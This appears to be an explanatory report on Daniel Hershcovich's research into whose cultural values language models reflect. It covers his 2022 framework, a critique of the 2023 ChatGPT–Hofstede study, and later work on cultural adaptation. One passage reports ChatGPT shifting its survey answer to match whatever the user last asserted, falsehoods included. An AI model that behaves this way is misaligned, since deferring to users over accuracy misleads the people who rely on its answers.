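# Daniel Hershcovich on whose values language models should reflect

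## 2022: The argument that language technology must fit cultures as well as languages

Daniel Hershcovich is a computer scientist at the University of Copenhagen who works on natural language processing (NLP), the field behind machine translation, search and chatbots. Since 2022 he has argued, usually with co-authors, that language technology leans towards Western and especially American norms, and that developers should adapt it to the people who use it. In this work, "culture" means the beliefs, values, knowledge and practices that a group's members learn and share. The group does not have to match the speakers of one language or the people of one country.

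Hershcovich came to the subject from a more technical one, meaning representation parsing, which turns sentences into diagrams of who did what to whom. He wrote his doctorate on it at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem and worked on Project Debater at IBM Research from 2008 to 2019, according to his profile on Underline, a site for conference talks. The publications on culture listed on his homepage begin in 2022 and have since extended to recipes, offensive language and historical Danish and Norwegian novels.

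### How a language model comes by its values

A large language model is a program that continues text. Its developers first train it on an enormous quantity of writing, much of it from the web, until it predicts each next word well. They don't specify its values at this stage, but writing is full of assumptions about what is polite, normal or shameful, and a model that predicts the writing well will reproduce many of them. *Identity-Aware Large Language Models require Cultural Reasoning* (2025) gives the example that a typical model's training text mentions Christmas much more often than Diwali, and New York more often than Nairobi.

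Even within English, training text favours American forms. In *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?*, Nayeem and Rafiei (2026) searched six public training corpora for 1,813 matched pairs of American and British forms. For pairs that differ in spelling, the American form made up 73 to 87 per cent of cases, depending on the corpus. Spelling gives some idea of whose writing a model learns from, although it is not itself a value.

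Developers then tune the model into an assistant. They first train it to imitate good answers (supervised fine-tuning), then train it on pairs of answers labelled to show which is better (preference optimisation). In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) put 550 value-laden questions to models at intervals during this tuning and used another model to classify the answers as supportive, neutral or opposed. When they tuned a small Llama model on real conversations with an earlier chatbot, the probability of a neutral answer about immigration rose by 0.38. When they tuned the same model on synthetic instructions, it became barely more neutral and moved by 0.15 towards support. Preference optimisation on standard data then changed little, because the better and worse answers in each pair mostly took the same stance. It could also reshape the model's values when the paired answers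 differed in stance.

Tuning can also amplify the majority in its data, giving that group's views more weight in the model's answers than they had in the data. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, tuned models on survey answers from pairs of American groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, in eleven mixtures. They divided the number of a model's answers that matched one group's majority view by the number that matched either group's. If a group supplied 70 per cent of the data, a score above 0.7 meant its views had been amplified. Every model they tried showed amplification on questions that the tuning had covered. The effect was smaller when the model reasoned before answering. All the groups were American, so the result applies to differences between countries only by analogy.

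*Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) reports that tuning AceGPT-7B on Arabic text did not move its survey answers towards Arab values. The paper attributes much of the Western lean in models' answers to the survey itself, which has ten questions in English whose answers researchers reduce to a point on a two-dimensional map. The AceGPT-7B result is limited evidence because it comes from a single small model. There is good evidence that training text shapes a model's answers, but not that it accounts for the whole Western lean in survey results.

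### Why a language is not a culture

A system can handle a language but miss the culture of its speakers. Yorùbá, a West African language with over 40 million speakers, has a greeting formula built on the word *kú*, which in other settings means "die". *Integrating Yorùbá cultural greetings into machine translation* (Akinade, Alabi and colleagues, 2023) reports that in January 2023 Google Translate turned a sentence meaning "Good morning and compliment for this period" into "Die every day, and die at this time." The system handled other Yorùbá better, scoring 31 for film dialogue but only 9 for greetings on a standard measure of overlap with human translations. Tuning another model on a small amount of relevant local material, 600 example sentences, raised its score on greetings from 4 to almost 30.

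Later tests support this argument. *Multilingual != Multicultural* (2025) compares successive models from Google's Gemma family and from OpenAI on cultural alignment, meaning how closely a model's answers match the values or norms of a group. Alignment improved along with ability for Portuguese, but followed no steady pattern for some other languages. *MSQA* (2026) tested 21 leading models on 1,064 questions from native sources in 11 language groups and found a similar gap between fluency and cultural knowledge. It uses the term "Illusion of Cultural Alignment" for the way fluency leads users to expect an understanding that the models lack.

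### The framework and its four dimensions

Before chatbots became popular, Hershcovich, Frank and colleagues (2022) made the general case that language technology must fit cultures as well as languages in *Challenges and Strategies in Cross-Cultural NLP*. The paper has fourteen authors, most of them at the University of Copenhagen, and appeared at ACL, a leading conference in the field. They point out that English speakers hold different worldviews, while the Nordic countries have a fairly homogeneous culture despite speaking several languages. In the slides for a talk of the same name, Hershcovich (2022) summarized the message as "NLP is for people (not just languages)".

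Hershcovich and his co-authors name four dimensions in which cultures vary and a system can be biased. *Linguistic form and style* is how people express things. A Polish speaker can politely offer help with an imperative, but an English speaker would find that rude and ask a question instead, so a translation that keeps the grammar may sound impolite. *Common ground* is the knowledge speakers can assume they share, including how they categorize the world. A Danish *kop* may be a cup or a mug in English, and a translator who can't see the object cannot always tell which.

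The authors use *aboutness* to mean what people care to talk about. Researchers often test sentiment analysis, the automatic detection of approval and disapproval, on beer reviews, which mean little where nobody drinks beer. *Objectives and values* are the goals people strive for, including what they want from the technology. Researchers who work on automatic summaries, for example, assume that shorter is better. Values also matter for the beer reviews, because a system full of them may be offensive as well as irrelevant where religion forbids alcohol.

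The authors admit that the dimensions overlap. For instance, levels of formality in Japanese belong to style but reflect a social hierarchy. Objectives and values still pose a different kind of problem from the other dimensions, because people may disagree about what a system is for, and more data will not resolve whom its developers should follow. When a system misjudges Polish politeness, by contrast, its developers know what a correction would look like.

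### Data, training and translation

The paper's practical advice covers three areas. On *data collection*, the authors cite an audit of C4, a web corpus widely used for training. The corpus leans towards American government institutions and mainstream American media, and the filter that removes obscene words also removes a disproportionate amount of text by and about minorities. They ask for sources that suit the intended users and for annotators of varied backgrounds. When annotators disagree, for example about whether a post is hateful, researchers should publish all the judgements, not only the majority's. Translating English datasets is cheaper but keeps their American cultural assumptions. In one such dataset, the "common sense" inference is that a parent of four is more likely to go trick-or-treating than someone without children.

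*Model training* offers a partial remedy. Ordinary training minimises the average error over all examples, so a model can serve a small group badly and still score well. Group distributionally robust optimisation instead minimises the error for whichever group fares worst. The paper reports mixed results, with no benefit for Creole languages that have little data. It also notes that such methods have so far balanced languages, and an equal share for Spanish does not balance Spain against Argentina. To balance cultures, someone has to decide how finely to divide people, from single individuals, which threatens privacy, to all Spanish speakers at once.

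Hershcovich and his co-authors treat adapting the content itself as part of *translation*. Their example is "I saw Merkel eating a Berliner from Dietsch on the ICE", which is unclear to anyone who does not know that Dietsch is a German bakery chain or that the ICE is an express train. A translator can add an explanation or substitute local counterparts. Hershcovich's slides show an American version with Biden, a Boston Cream from Dunkin' Donuts and the Acela train. Substitution keeps the flavour of the sentence but changes the facts, so it suits a joke better than a news report.

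### The "impossible position"

The paper's paragraph on conflicting objectives bears most directly on whose values a model should reflect. Hershcovich and colleagues hold that users deserve technology that suits their culture and preserves its values, norms and ethics. They also hold that cultures contain attitudes that hurt some of their members, such as sexism, and that NLP should help reduce the harm. They see work against bias as an attempt to make existing cultures fairer. Developers therefore have to both preserve a culture and change it, which Hershcovich and colleagues call an "impossible position".

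Suppose a careers chatbot serves a country where most people think scarce jobs should go to men first. If it follows the majority, it will advise a woman to give way to male applicants, even though she is also a user and as much a member of the culture as anyone else. Otherwise, it overrides a norm that most of its users accept.

Hershcovich and his co-authors would not let the majority's norm decide the case for that country, as a relativist would, because they think it dangerous to leave marginalised groups exposed when developers could reduce the bias against them. But they do not apply one standard everywhere either. They think it equally dangerous for members of one culture to impose values on another, which they liken to colonisation, and they note that the biases NLP researchers call unwanted are unwanted by the researchers' own values. They think it is not enough to add data from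 outside Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic ("WEIRD") societies unless the people there can also put their own goals first.

Hershcovich and his co-authors offer a procedure rather than a rule. They say developers should work with members of the culture in question, whom they consider best equipped to judge which parts of it can properly be challenged. They also call for an international regulatory instrument, which they say UNESCO is preparing. They leave the rest open, writing in their ethics statement that "It is not our place to settle this conflict".

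A weakness of consultation is that members of a culture disagree, and those whom its norms hurt may have the least say in who speaks for it. Hershcovich and his co-authors warn about power relations when they discuss who takes part in collecting data, but they do not say whom to consult about the careers chatbot or what to do when the answers conflict. An international instrument, with human rights the obvious candidate, would help by fixing some answers in advance for everybody, but that is a step towards the common standard they hesitate to impose. The passage is best read as a statement of the problem, since a developer must still decide how the chatbot should answer the woman.

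In his own slides, Hershcovich described the conflict somewhat differently, as one between researchers, practitioners, end-users and regulators, who may each want something different from the same system. The next slide, titled "AI alignment", cites a method for tuning models on datasets written to reflect chosen values. He was thus already connecting cultural difference with the question of how to make AI systems follow human intentions.

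### How researchers took it up and revised it

A workshop series, Cross-Cultural Considerations in NLP (C3NLP), gave this research a regular meeting place. Hershcovich did not start the series and was not one of the five editors of *Proceedings of the First Workshop on Cross-Cultural Considerations in NLP (C3NLP)* (2023), but he gave an invited talk at the first meeting and co-wrote two of its twelve papers, including the study of ChatGPT's values. He co-edited the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Cross-Cultural Considerations in NLP* (2024) and helped organise the 2025 and 2026 meetings. In the call for papers in *The 4th Workshop on Cross-Cultural Considerations in NLP*, C3NLP sought work "beyond multi-lingual and cross-lingual research", which is the 2022 paper's theme. In 2025 C3NLP invited speakers from outside computing, including Lise Dobrin, a linguist who has worked with Arapesh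 people in Papua New Guinea for nearly thirty years.

Yang also teaches the framework's four dimensions in *Culture and Values in LLMs*, a lecture for a Stanford course, and credits several slides to Hershcovich. One of those slides shows a prompt asking a model for a one-sentence recipe for kale chips in ten languages.

In *Culture is Not Trivia*, Zhou, Bamman and Bleaman (2025) cite the 2022 paper for the point that language technology must cope with cultural differences, but argue that the field has no theory of what culture is. They found that 36 per cent of 57 papers on culture from 2022 to 2024 used nationality as a stand-in for culture, and that many of the papers listed this choice as a limitation. Drawing on sociolinguistics, they describe culture as something people keep making through interaction, so a fixed list of facts about a nation misses it and may record only stereotypes.

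Liu, Gurevych and Korhonen (2025) made the fullest revision of the 2022 paper's categories in *Culturally Aware and Adapted NLP*, a survey in the journal TACL that covers 127 publications from the field's leading conferences and journals. They credit the 2022 paper with laying "vital foundations", but find that its categories are broad, lack a shared definition of culture, and cover little of social interaction, which anthropologists treat as central. Their replacement has three branches. The ideational branch covers concepts, knowledge, values, norms and morals, and artifacts such as poems. The linguistic branch covers dialects and styles. The social branch, the main addition, covers the relationship between speakers, the setting, the purpose of the exchange and the speakers' demographics. Aboutness is no longer a separate category, and differences in it are treated as one result of how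 groups rank their values.

The change has practical uses. Chinese has separate words for elder and younger siblings, and Korean and Japanese speakers can break a norm by using the wrong level of politeness for the person they are addressing. A developer who knows only the user's country cannot get either right. "Challenges and Strategies in Cross-Cultural NLP" mentioned the Japanese case in 2022 but classed it as style, which makes it easy to treat as a matter of wording.

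When Liu, Gurevych and Korhonen sorted the literature by the new scheme, they found few resources on social elements and a general reliance on standard languages and national borders. Most datasets were for testing models rather than training them. They found no work that measured whether a model acts on a culture's customs unprompted or only recognises them when asked. On values, they report many studies showing that models align best with WEIRD populations, but no settled answer on how to improve that or whom to collect the data from. Their first recommendation is to consult the target groups throughout design wherever possible, as the 2022 paper had also concluded.

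## 2023: The ChatGPT study and the claim that it promotes American values

Soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022, Hershcovich and five co-authors tested how well it could answer questions as people in different countries would. *Assessing Cross-Cultural Alignment between ChatGPT and Human Societies* (Cao, Zhou et al., 2023) reported that its answers fitted American culture best. When Hershcovich presented the result to the public that summer, he went further, saying that ChatGPT promotes American values among its users. The study is small and addresses only part of that claim.

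### How the study scored ChatGPT

Cao and colleagues used the Hofstede survey, which has 24 questions, many about work, and produces six scores per country. The scores measure power distance (how readily people accept unequal power), individualism, masculinity (how much they prize achievement and success), uncertainty avoidance (how uneasy they are in unclear situations), long-term orientation and indulgence.

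Geert Hofstede BV's *Values Survey Module 2013 Questionnaire* (2013) asks respondents how important various things would be "to you" in an ideal job. Cao and colleagues did not want to credit ChatGPT with an identity, so they put the questions in the third person: "For an average Chinese, doing work that is interesting is", followed by five options from "of utmost importance" (1) to "of very little or no importance" (5). ChatGPT therefore had to predict what other people value rather than state values of its own.

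The difference matters in newer models too. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026) put questions from the World Values Survey, a repeated international survey of beliefs and values, to four recent models. The answers often changed substantially depending on whether the prompt gave the user's country, told the model to play someone from that country, or asked about that country's people in the third person.

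The study covered the United States, China, Germany, Japan and Spain. For each country, Cao and colleagues asked all 24 questions in English, then again with an opening that referred to the country's culture instead of its average person. For every country except the United States, they also asked in the main local language. They repeated a question until ChatGPT chose an option, and averaged the options if it chose more than one.

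Each of the six scores comes from four answers:

score = a × (first answer − second answer) + b × (third answer − fourth answer) + C

The weights a and b lie between 25 and 40, and C is a constant that moves the scores into a convenient range. For individualism, both weights are 35, and the answers concern, in order, job security, time for personal life, a job that family and friends respect, and interesting work. Since 1 means most important, a country scores as more individualist if its people value personal time and interesting work more than security and respect.

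In English, ChatGPT rated these four things 1, 1.5, 3 and 1 for the average Chinese person, which gives a score of 35 × (1 − 1.5) + 35 × (3 − 1) = 52.5. In Chinese, it rated interesting work 3 instead of 1. With the other answers held fixed, that change would lower the score by 70 points to −17.5, on a scale where country scores normally run from about 0 to 100. A half-point change in one answer moves the score by 17.5 points.

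### Why the correlations support little

Cao and colleagues then compared ChatGPT's six scores for each country with the survey's scores for that country's people. They used Spearman's correlation, which ranks the six scores in each list and measures how well the two orders agree, from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse. The p-value, in brackets below, is the chance of a correlation at least that strong, in either direction, if the two orders were unrelated.

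| Country | English, "average" person | English, reworded | Local language |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.70 (0.12) | 0.41 (0.42) | – |
| China | −0.77 (0.07) | 0.32 (0.54) | 0.54 (0.27) |
| Germany | −0.66 (0.16) | −0.14 (0.79) | 0.20 (0.70) |
| Japan | −0.06 (0.91) | 0.12 (0.82) | 0.14 (0.79) |
| Spain | 0.26 (0.62) | −0.06 (0.91) | 0.32 (0.54) |

With either English prompt, the United States has the highest correlation, and the other four countries have higher correlations when the prompt is in the local language than with the first English prompt. But none of these correlations is significant at the usual threshold of p < 0.05. With only six scores to rank, a correlation has to reach about 0.81 to be significant, and unrelated rankings would produce one as strong as the American 0.70 about one time in eight. Rewording the English question lowered the American correlation to 0.41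 and moved China's from −0.77 to 0.32. The only significant correlation in the paper is Spain's, at 0.93 (p = 0.01), when Cao and colleagues combined the English and Spanish prompts. It is higher than any American correlation, and one significant result among 18 correlations is about what chance would produce.

The constants cause a more basic problem. Hofstede's method does not disclose them, as *LLMs and Cultural Values* (2025) points out, and Cao and colleagues set them all to zero. This matters because they rank the six dimensions against one another, and a different constant for one dimension, such as indulgence, could change the order and with it the correlation. It would not matter in a comparison of countries on individualism alone, because every country would shift by the same amount. *Multilingual != Multicultural* also objects that the formulas fit the correlations among people's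 answers, which may differ from those among a model's answers. Cao and colleagues also used the 2013 revision of the questionnaire, while the human scores come from the original survey, according to *Measuring Cultural Dimensions* (2021).

Judging by the weights in its appendix, the paper's table of scores also swaps the rows for masculinity and uncertainty avoidance, and the error carried over into the correlations. Correcting it and recalculating with Hofstede's published country scores raises the first American figure from 0.70 to 0.84, which would count as significant, and lowers Spain's from 0.26 to −0.89. The correction favours the paper's conclusion about the United States, but a result that changes this much when two rows are swapped is not firm.

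Cao and colleagues also checked how consistent ChatGPT's answers were when the wording or language of the prompt changed. They report that answers to the two English prompts agreed on 79 per cent of questions for the United States, 58 per cent for China and 71 per cent for each of the other countries. Agreement between the first English prompt and the local-language prompt ranged from 79 per cent for Chinese to 42 per cent for Japanese. The answers in the appendix reproduce these rates only if a difference of half a point counts as agreement. If only exact matches count, the American rate falls to 13 questions out of 24.

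In a last test, Cao and colleagues tried to correct ChatGPT in conversation, using one question about how important interesting work is to the average Chinese person. ChatGPT first answered 1.5. It changed its answer to 2.5 when they told it that Chinese people care more about other things, such as contributing to family and society. It answered 3.5 when they mentioned a Chinese friend who thought interesting work hardly mattered, and 1.0 when they insisted that everyone in China thinks it is of utmost importance.

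They conclude that ChatGPT takes in correct information and keeps its own view when the information is irrelevant, but also accepts falsehoods. The scores contradict the claim about irrelevant information, since the remark about the friend moved the answer most. ChatGPT may simply have gone along with whatever the user said last, but one question is too few to tell.

### Whether ChatGPT gave American answers about other people

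Even solid correlations would show only that ChatGPT describes Americans better than it describes the Chinese or the Germans. They would not show that it gives American answers about the Chinese, because it could be wrong about them in other ways. To show that, Cao and colleagues would have had to compare ChatGPT's answers about other countries with American scores, and they never do. They nonetheless write that English prompts bias the answers "towards American culture", and illustrate the effect of language with two questions, one about interesting work in China and one about personal time in Japan.

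The answers in the appendix allow a rough check. When ChatGPT answered in English, its ratings for China matched those for Americans on 9 of the 24 questions, compared with 10 for Germany, 10 for Japan and 5 for Spain. In the local languages, the counts were 4, 8, 6 and 10. The answers matched those for Americans more often in English for China, Germany and Japan, but less often for Spain. In every case, most of the answers differed from those for Americans.

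The missing comparison with real Americans gives a similar result. With the two rows corrected, ChatGPT's English scores for China correlate at 0.77 with Hofstede's American scores and at −0.71 with his Chinese ones. Spain's correlate at 0.60 with the American scores and Germany's at 0.43, both well above the correlation with the country's own scores. Japan's do not resemble the American scores (−0.20). This gives some support to the paper's reading, especially on China, but it has the same weaknesses as the original correlations, and the missing constants alone could have produced the resemblance. ChatGPT's scores for most of the countries are high on indulgence and low on uncertainty avoidance, which happens to be closer to the American order than to most of the others.

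### What Hershcovich said in July 2023

The University of Copenhagen publicized the study in a press release, *ChatGPT promotes American norms and values* (2023). In it Hershcovich says that ChatGPT "presents American values even when specifically asked about those of other countries", and so promotes American values among its users. He also says that ChatGPT can be seen as "a kind of cultural imperialist tool" that the United States uses, through its companies, to promote its values, "though perhaps unintentionally".

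In the same release, co-author Laura Cabello makes a narrower claim that is closer to the data. She says that ChatGPT's answer depends on the language of the question, and that it fits American culture in English but not in Chinese or Japanese.

The release also overstates its main example. It reports ChatGPT's Chinese-language answer on interesting work as "of little importance", which would score 4. In the paper, ChatGPT answers that interesting work might be "moderately important" or "fairly important" to Chinese people, which Cao and colleagues score as 3. The Chinese and English answers do differ, but by less than the release suggests.

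Hershcovich has also described the work more modestly. His homepage lists a talk he gave that September to the technology office of the Danish Ministry of Culture as "Assessing Knowledge of Cultural Values in ChatGPT". A question about "an average Chinese" tests this kind of knowledge.

In July, Hershcovich claimed that models' answers reflect American values and that users adopt those values. The 2023 study has no data on users, so it can provide evidence only about the first claim.

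### Whether the default is American

A more direct way to find a model's default is to ask questions without naming a country. Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023) did this in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, telling five OpenAI models to answer ten World Values Survey questions as an average human being. The answers came closest to those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries, a group that includes Sweden and New Zealand as well as the United States. The prompts were all in English, so the study doesn't show how the models respond to people writing in other languages.

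*Multilingual != Multicultural* makes the comparison that the 2023 study lacks. The researchers asked six models to imagine surveying ten random people on a topic, without saying where those people lived, so the language of the prompt was the only clue. They then tested whether the share in favour matched real opinion better in the United States or in the countries where the language is native. In English, all six models leaned towards the United States over other English-speaking countries. Five also leaned towards the United States in Dutch and three in Danish, but none did in Portuguese. The American lean therefore depends on the language. The models' answers also varied much more between attempts than samples of real people do, so some of the differences between models may be noise.

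The published version of *LLMs and Cultural Values* (Rigouts Terryn and Bulté, 2026) reports on a larger study, in which ten models answered 63 survey questions in 11 languages. The models leaned towards the values of the Netherlands, Germany, the United States and Japan. They gave fairly neutral answers on most topics and progressive ones on some, such as social tolerance. The comparison covered only 11 countries, so the models might have resembled a country outside it, such as Sweden, even more closely.

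The ten models came from American, French and Chinese companies, and all showed much the same pattern. This counts against the idea that a model's values follow from its company's home country. But *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) cites a comparison of eight models in which the American-trained ones expressed less collectivism than the Chinese-trained ones. A company's home country may therefore affect some of a model's values without determining them all.

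Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026), in *Multilingual Large Language Models and cultural diversity*, show that the pattern also depends on the topic. They asked GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, how far various acts can be justified, using the languages of each country's survey. Overall, the answers fitted Western, rich, democratic countries best and made the rest of the world look more like those countries than it is. On abortion, divorce and similar personal matters, the answers clustered around typical Western values. But the model almost always condemned bribery, tax cheating and fare-dodging, and was stricter about them than the public in most countries, including Western ones. This strictness is hard to explain as a copy of any national culture. It could come from the model's tuning as an assistant, although Vicario and colleagues did not test this.

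All these studies treat a country as having one set of values. Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, also looked at individuals within countries. They put 47 questions from the European Social Survey to ten commercial models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, asking each one 20 times in English. They compared each model's most frequent answers with those of 50,116 people in 29 European countries and Israel. A person whose answers were identical to the model's would score 1, and people scored lower the further their answers were from the model's.

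The models agreed most with people in Sweden and least with people in Bulgaria, with an average gap of 0.09 across the ten models. Protestants scored 0.05 higher than Muslims, and people who found it easy to live on their household's income scored almost 0.04 higher than those who found it hardest. Agreement also rose with education and was lower among more religious people. Wightman and colleagues suggest that the questions on gender equality and on gay and lesbian rights may explain part of the religious difference, because most models either declined to answer them or answered in favour of equal rights.

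These gaps are small on a scale from 0 to 1, but country and social position together accounted for between 28 and 43 per cent of the variation in individual scores, depending on the model. Country alone explained about as much as all 15 social characteristics together. Differences between countries remained after Wightman and colleagues reweighted the samples to have the same social make-up, so Sweden does not score higher merely because its people are richer or better educated. However, country explained much less for most of the models on a narrower set of 21 questions about basic personal values, so how national a model's values look depends partly on what the researcher counts as a value.

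The survey has no American respondents, so the study cannot show whether an American would have scored higher than a Swede. It does show that "Western" is too broad a label, since a poor, devout Bulgarian is also a European. The evidence best supports describing the models' default outlook as broadly Western and socially liberal, closest to that of educated, well-off people. An extra lean towards the United States appears in some models and languages.

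### Whether users take the values up

Hershcovich returned to the effect on people in an August 2024 workshop talk called "Reversing the Alignment Paradigm: LLMs Shaping Human Cultural Norms, Behaviors, and Attitudes". The title reverses the usual question about cultural alignment, from how models come to match people to how people come to match models. Researchers have to observe users to answer that, because surveying a model doesn't show how it affects them.

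In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2025), Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha had 118 people from India and the United States write short texts on culturally specific subjects, some with suggestions from a language model and some without. The suggestions made the Indian participants write more like the Americans, in both content and style. The Indian participants adapted their writing more to the suggestions but saved less time than the Americans.

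This experiment is much better evidence for Hershcovich's claim about users than anything in the 2023 study, because it compares people's writing with and without the model. It also shows how a model could influence people without arguing for anything or being intended to, since accepting a suggested phrase is easier than typing one's own. But the experiment measured what people wrote while the suggestions were on the screen. An Indian who accepts an American-sounding description of a festival may not think about the festival any differently, and may write as before once the suggestions are gone.

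*LLMs and Cultural Values* cites a growing number of studies in which language models influenced people's beliefs. But persuading people on a particular question does not show that everyday use moves a population towards American values. To test that, researchers would have to follow users in several countries for months, measure their values before and after, and compare them with people who did not use the model. Until someone does, "promotes American values" is a reasonable worry about what ChatGPT might do to its users, but the 2023 study does not establish that it has happened.

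## 2023 to 2026: Adapting models to different cultures, and the limits of adaptation

Hershcovich concluded in his invited talk at the first C3NLP workshop, *Cultural Adaptation with and of Language Models* (Hershcovich, 2023), that language models are "not culturally universal, but they can be adapted". He gave the talk two months before he criticised ChatGPT in public.

Cultural adaptation means changing a model, or a text it produces, to suit the knowledge, customs and values of a particular group. Developers can change a model by setting its objectives together with the people it will serve, or by transferring what it has learned about one culture to another. They can also leave the model unchanged and name a country or culture in the prompt, which is called cultural prompting. They can adapt a text by having a model rewrite it for readers elsewhere, as a translator might with the sentence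 about Merkel and the Berliner.

Hershcovich illustrated the need for cultural adaptation with an example from other researchers. They gave GPT-3, an OpenAI model older than ChatGPT, a German text about the suffering of refugees and the duty to treat them according to the principles of the German constitution. The model's summary began "I am in favor of limiting immigration." On his slide, Hershcovich described the values as "altered to reflect US culture". The summary is plainly wrong, but Americans are not the only people who want to limit immigration, so the example is stronger evidence that the model distorted the text than that the distortion came from US culture.

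### Who chooses the target culture

Adapting a model requires deciding whom to adapt it to. In the talk, Hershcovich asked who should decide, and listed researchers, practitioners, end-users, affected communities and regulators. The similar list in his 2022 slides did not include affected communities. They matter because a system can harm people who never use it, such as job applicants screened by an employer's chatbot.

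His example of a regulator was the Cyberspace Administration of China, whose draft rule of 11 April 2023 required AI-generated content to reflect "the core values of socialism". The final rules, in force since August 2023, kept a requirement to uphold those values. The slide quotes the draft without comment, but the example shows that "adapt the model to China" doesn't specify whose values to adopt. A model that follows the rule adapts to the Chinese state's values, which its users may not share. A company that chooses the values itself doesn't consult those users either.

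### Recipes, ingredients and wine

Much of Hershcovich's own work on adaptation concerns food, where the choice of target culture is less contentious. One of his slides pairs two recipes for cold okra salad. The English one lists 8 ounces of okra, 2 teaspoons of light soy sauce, "or soy sauce", and a little green Sichuan pepper oil. The Chinese one lists about 20 pods, two or three spoonfuls of light soy sauce, several cloves of garlic and salt to taste. An American cook using a literal translation would not know how big the spoon is. Someone adapting the recipe has to convert the quantities, suggest substitutes for hard-to-find ingredients and explain steps that a Chinese cook would already know, while keeping it the same dish.

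In *Cultural Adaptation of Recipes* (2024), Cao, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues, including Hershcovich, tested how well GPT-4, other language models, translation software and recipe search could adapt recipes between Chinese and English. They used automatic measures and human ratings. GPT-4 was impressive at adapting Chinese recipes for English-speaking cooks, but did worse than human writers at adapting English recipes for Chinese-speaking cooks. The human ratings are the better guide, because the automatic measures score similarity to a reference recipe, and a good adaptation may use different words or ingredients.

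*Bridging Cultures in the Kitchen* (Hu, Maistro and Hershcovich, 2024) instead treated the task as search, in which a system looks for an existing recipe from the other cuisine. Somebody in the target culture wrote the recipe it finds, though the recipe may be for a somewhat different dish. Either version of the task tests knowledge of ingredients, methods and style, and involves values only occasionally, for example when a religion forbids pork.

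*Does Mapo Tofu Contain Coffee?* (Zhou, Karidi and colleagues, 2024) tested models' knowledge of food alone. Its dataset, FmLAMA, draws on the ingredients listed for 33,600 dishes in Wikidata, a public database. Models completed sentences such as "Mapo tofu is a dish made with", and scored higher when the listed ingredients ranked near the top of their guesses. With English prompts, eight models averaged 22.0 out of 100 on American dishes and 7.4 on Russian ones.

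Zhou and colleagues describe this as a pronounced bias towards the United States, but Indian dishes scored slightly higher, at 22.2. When people judged guesses by Llama 3, the best model, British dishes scored highest, at 72, followed by American dishes at 70 and Chinese dishes at 69. The models therefore did well on food from several countries, most of them English-speaking.

Scores improved when the prompt named the dish's country, but Llama 3 did best with English prompts on every country's food. In the ChatGPT study, by contrast, prompting in the local language seemed to bring the answers closer to local values. Some of the errors reflected stereotypes, with pasta making up 47 per cent of Llama 3's wrong guesses for Italian dishes. A model that can identify a dish as Italian may still have little other information about it, and correct answers about ingredients would not show which values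 guide its advice.

The wine study asked more directly what a good adaptation should preserve. Zou, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Understand Wine Descriptors Across Cultures?*, collected professional reviews in Chinese and English, and had models translate some of them. Four master's students and a Master of Wine, all fluent in both languages, rated the results from 1 to 7. Three of their criteria concern culture:

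- *Cultural proximity* is the use of terms familiar to the reader. A Chinese reviewer might compare a wine to hawthorn cake where a European would mention blackcurrant.
- *Cultural neutrality* is the avoidance of unintended bad impressions. "Earthy" can be praise in English, but a literal Chinese translation suggests something dirty.
- *Cultural genuineness* is faithfulness to the flavour that the original describes. Clove and saffron have no local counterpart in China with a similar smell.

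The criteria can conflict. Raspberries are unfamiliar to many Chinese readers, so a translator might write "blueberry", which is easier to imagine but is a different fruit. Zou and colleagues found the same trade-off when they tried four prompts for translating into Chinese with ChatGPT:

| Prompt | Accuracy | Proximity | Genuineness | Neutrality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct translation | 6.38 | 4.38 | 6.31 | 5.81 |
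| Cultural prompt | 6.24 | 4.50 | 6.12 | 5.74 |
| Detailed cultural prompt | 5.75 | 4.88 | 5.69 | 5.69 |
| Self-explanation | 4.94 | 5.75 | 4.56 | 6.62 |

More familiar translations described the wine less accurately. In the main comparison, human translations into Chinese scored 5.8 for proximity and ChatGPT's scored 4.5, but ChatGPT's scored higher for genuineness, at 6.1 against 5.7. (The paper's text describes the human translations as the most genuine, which contradicts its own table.) The study is about taste and connotation, not views of what is right. But the trade-off could matter more elsewhere. For example, a news summary that replaces unfamiliar ideas with familiar ones may mislead readers.

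### Giving a model survey scores

Only one of these adaptation studies supplied a model with information about values. In *Bridging Cultural Nuances in Dialogue Agents through Cultural Value Surveys*, Cao, Chen and Hershcovich (2024) split English subtitles for films and television shows from 13 countries into eight-sentence dialogues. A model read the first five sentences and predicted the last three. The adapted version also estimated the country's six scores on the Hofstede survey from the dialogue and used them in its prediction.

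The scores slightly improved the mT5 model's overlap with the real dialogue in four of the five genres. In comedy, for instance, the overlap rose from 2.27 to 2.68 on a scale of 0 to 100, but in romance it fell from 2.28 to 2.17. A second model, mBART, gained six points in comedy and lost a little in romance and action. Even without the scores, its results ranged from 2.4 for drama to 23.5 for action, which suggests that its training was unstable and makes the gain in comedy hard to interpret.

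Every dialogue from a German film has the same six target scores, whether the characters are discussing love or an execution by the Inquisition. The scores may therefore have mainly identified the country, and the country's name might have helped as much. Matching a film's next lines is also a weak test of values, because a reply can differ from the script and suit the culture just as well.

Cao and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of cultural norm is unresolved, and assume that a chatbot should meet the needs of most of its users. This assumption is convenient for an experiment, but the 2022 paper had warned that it could leave minorities unprotected.

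### Would local models do better?

In the July 2023 press release, Hershcovich proposed a different remedy: countries should build their own models from local data. The University of Copenhagen reported his view that OpenAI had "no secret technology", only a large capacity that public initiatives would be able to match "down the road". His example was a Nordic language model that the Swedish research institute RISE was developing with other organisations.

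This was most likely GPT-SW3, which AI Sweden, the national AI centre, developed with RISE and others and released openly in 2023. It was trained on Swedish, Danish, Norwegian, Icelandic and English text, and its largest version has 40 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. The project showed that publicly supported researchers could build a Nordic model, but the model did not match OpenAI's best at the time. Three years later, the strongest models still come from private companies. Hershcovich set no date, so his forecast could still come true. But the capacity he played down is expensive, and a small country has to keep paying for it as the leading companies expand theirs.

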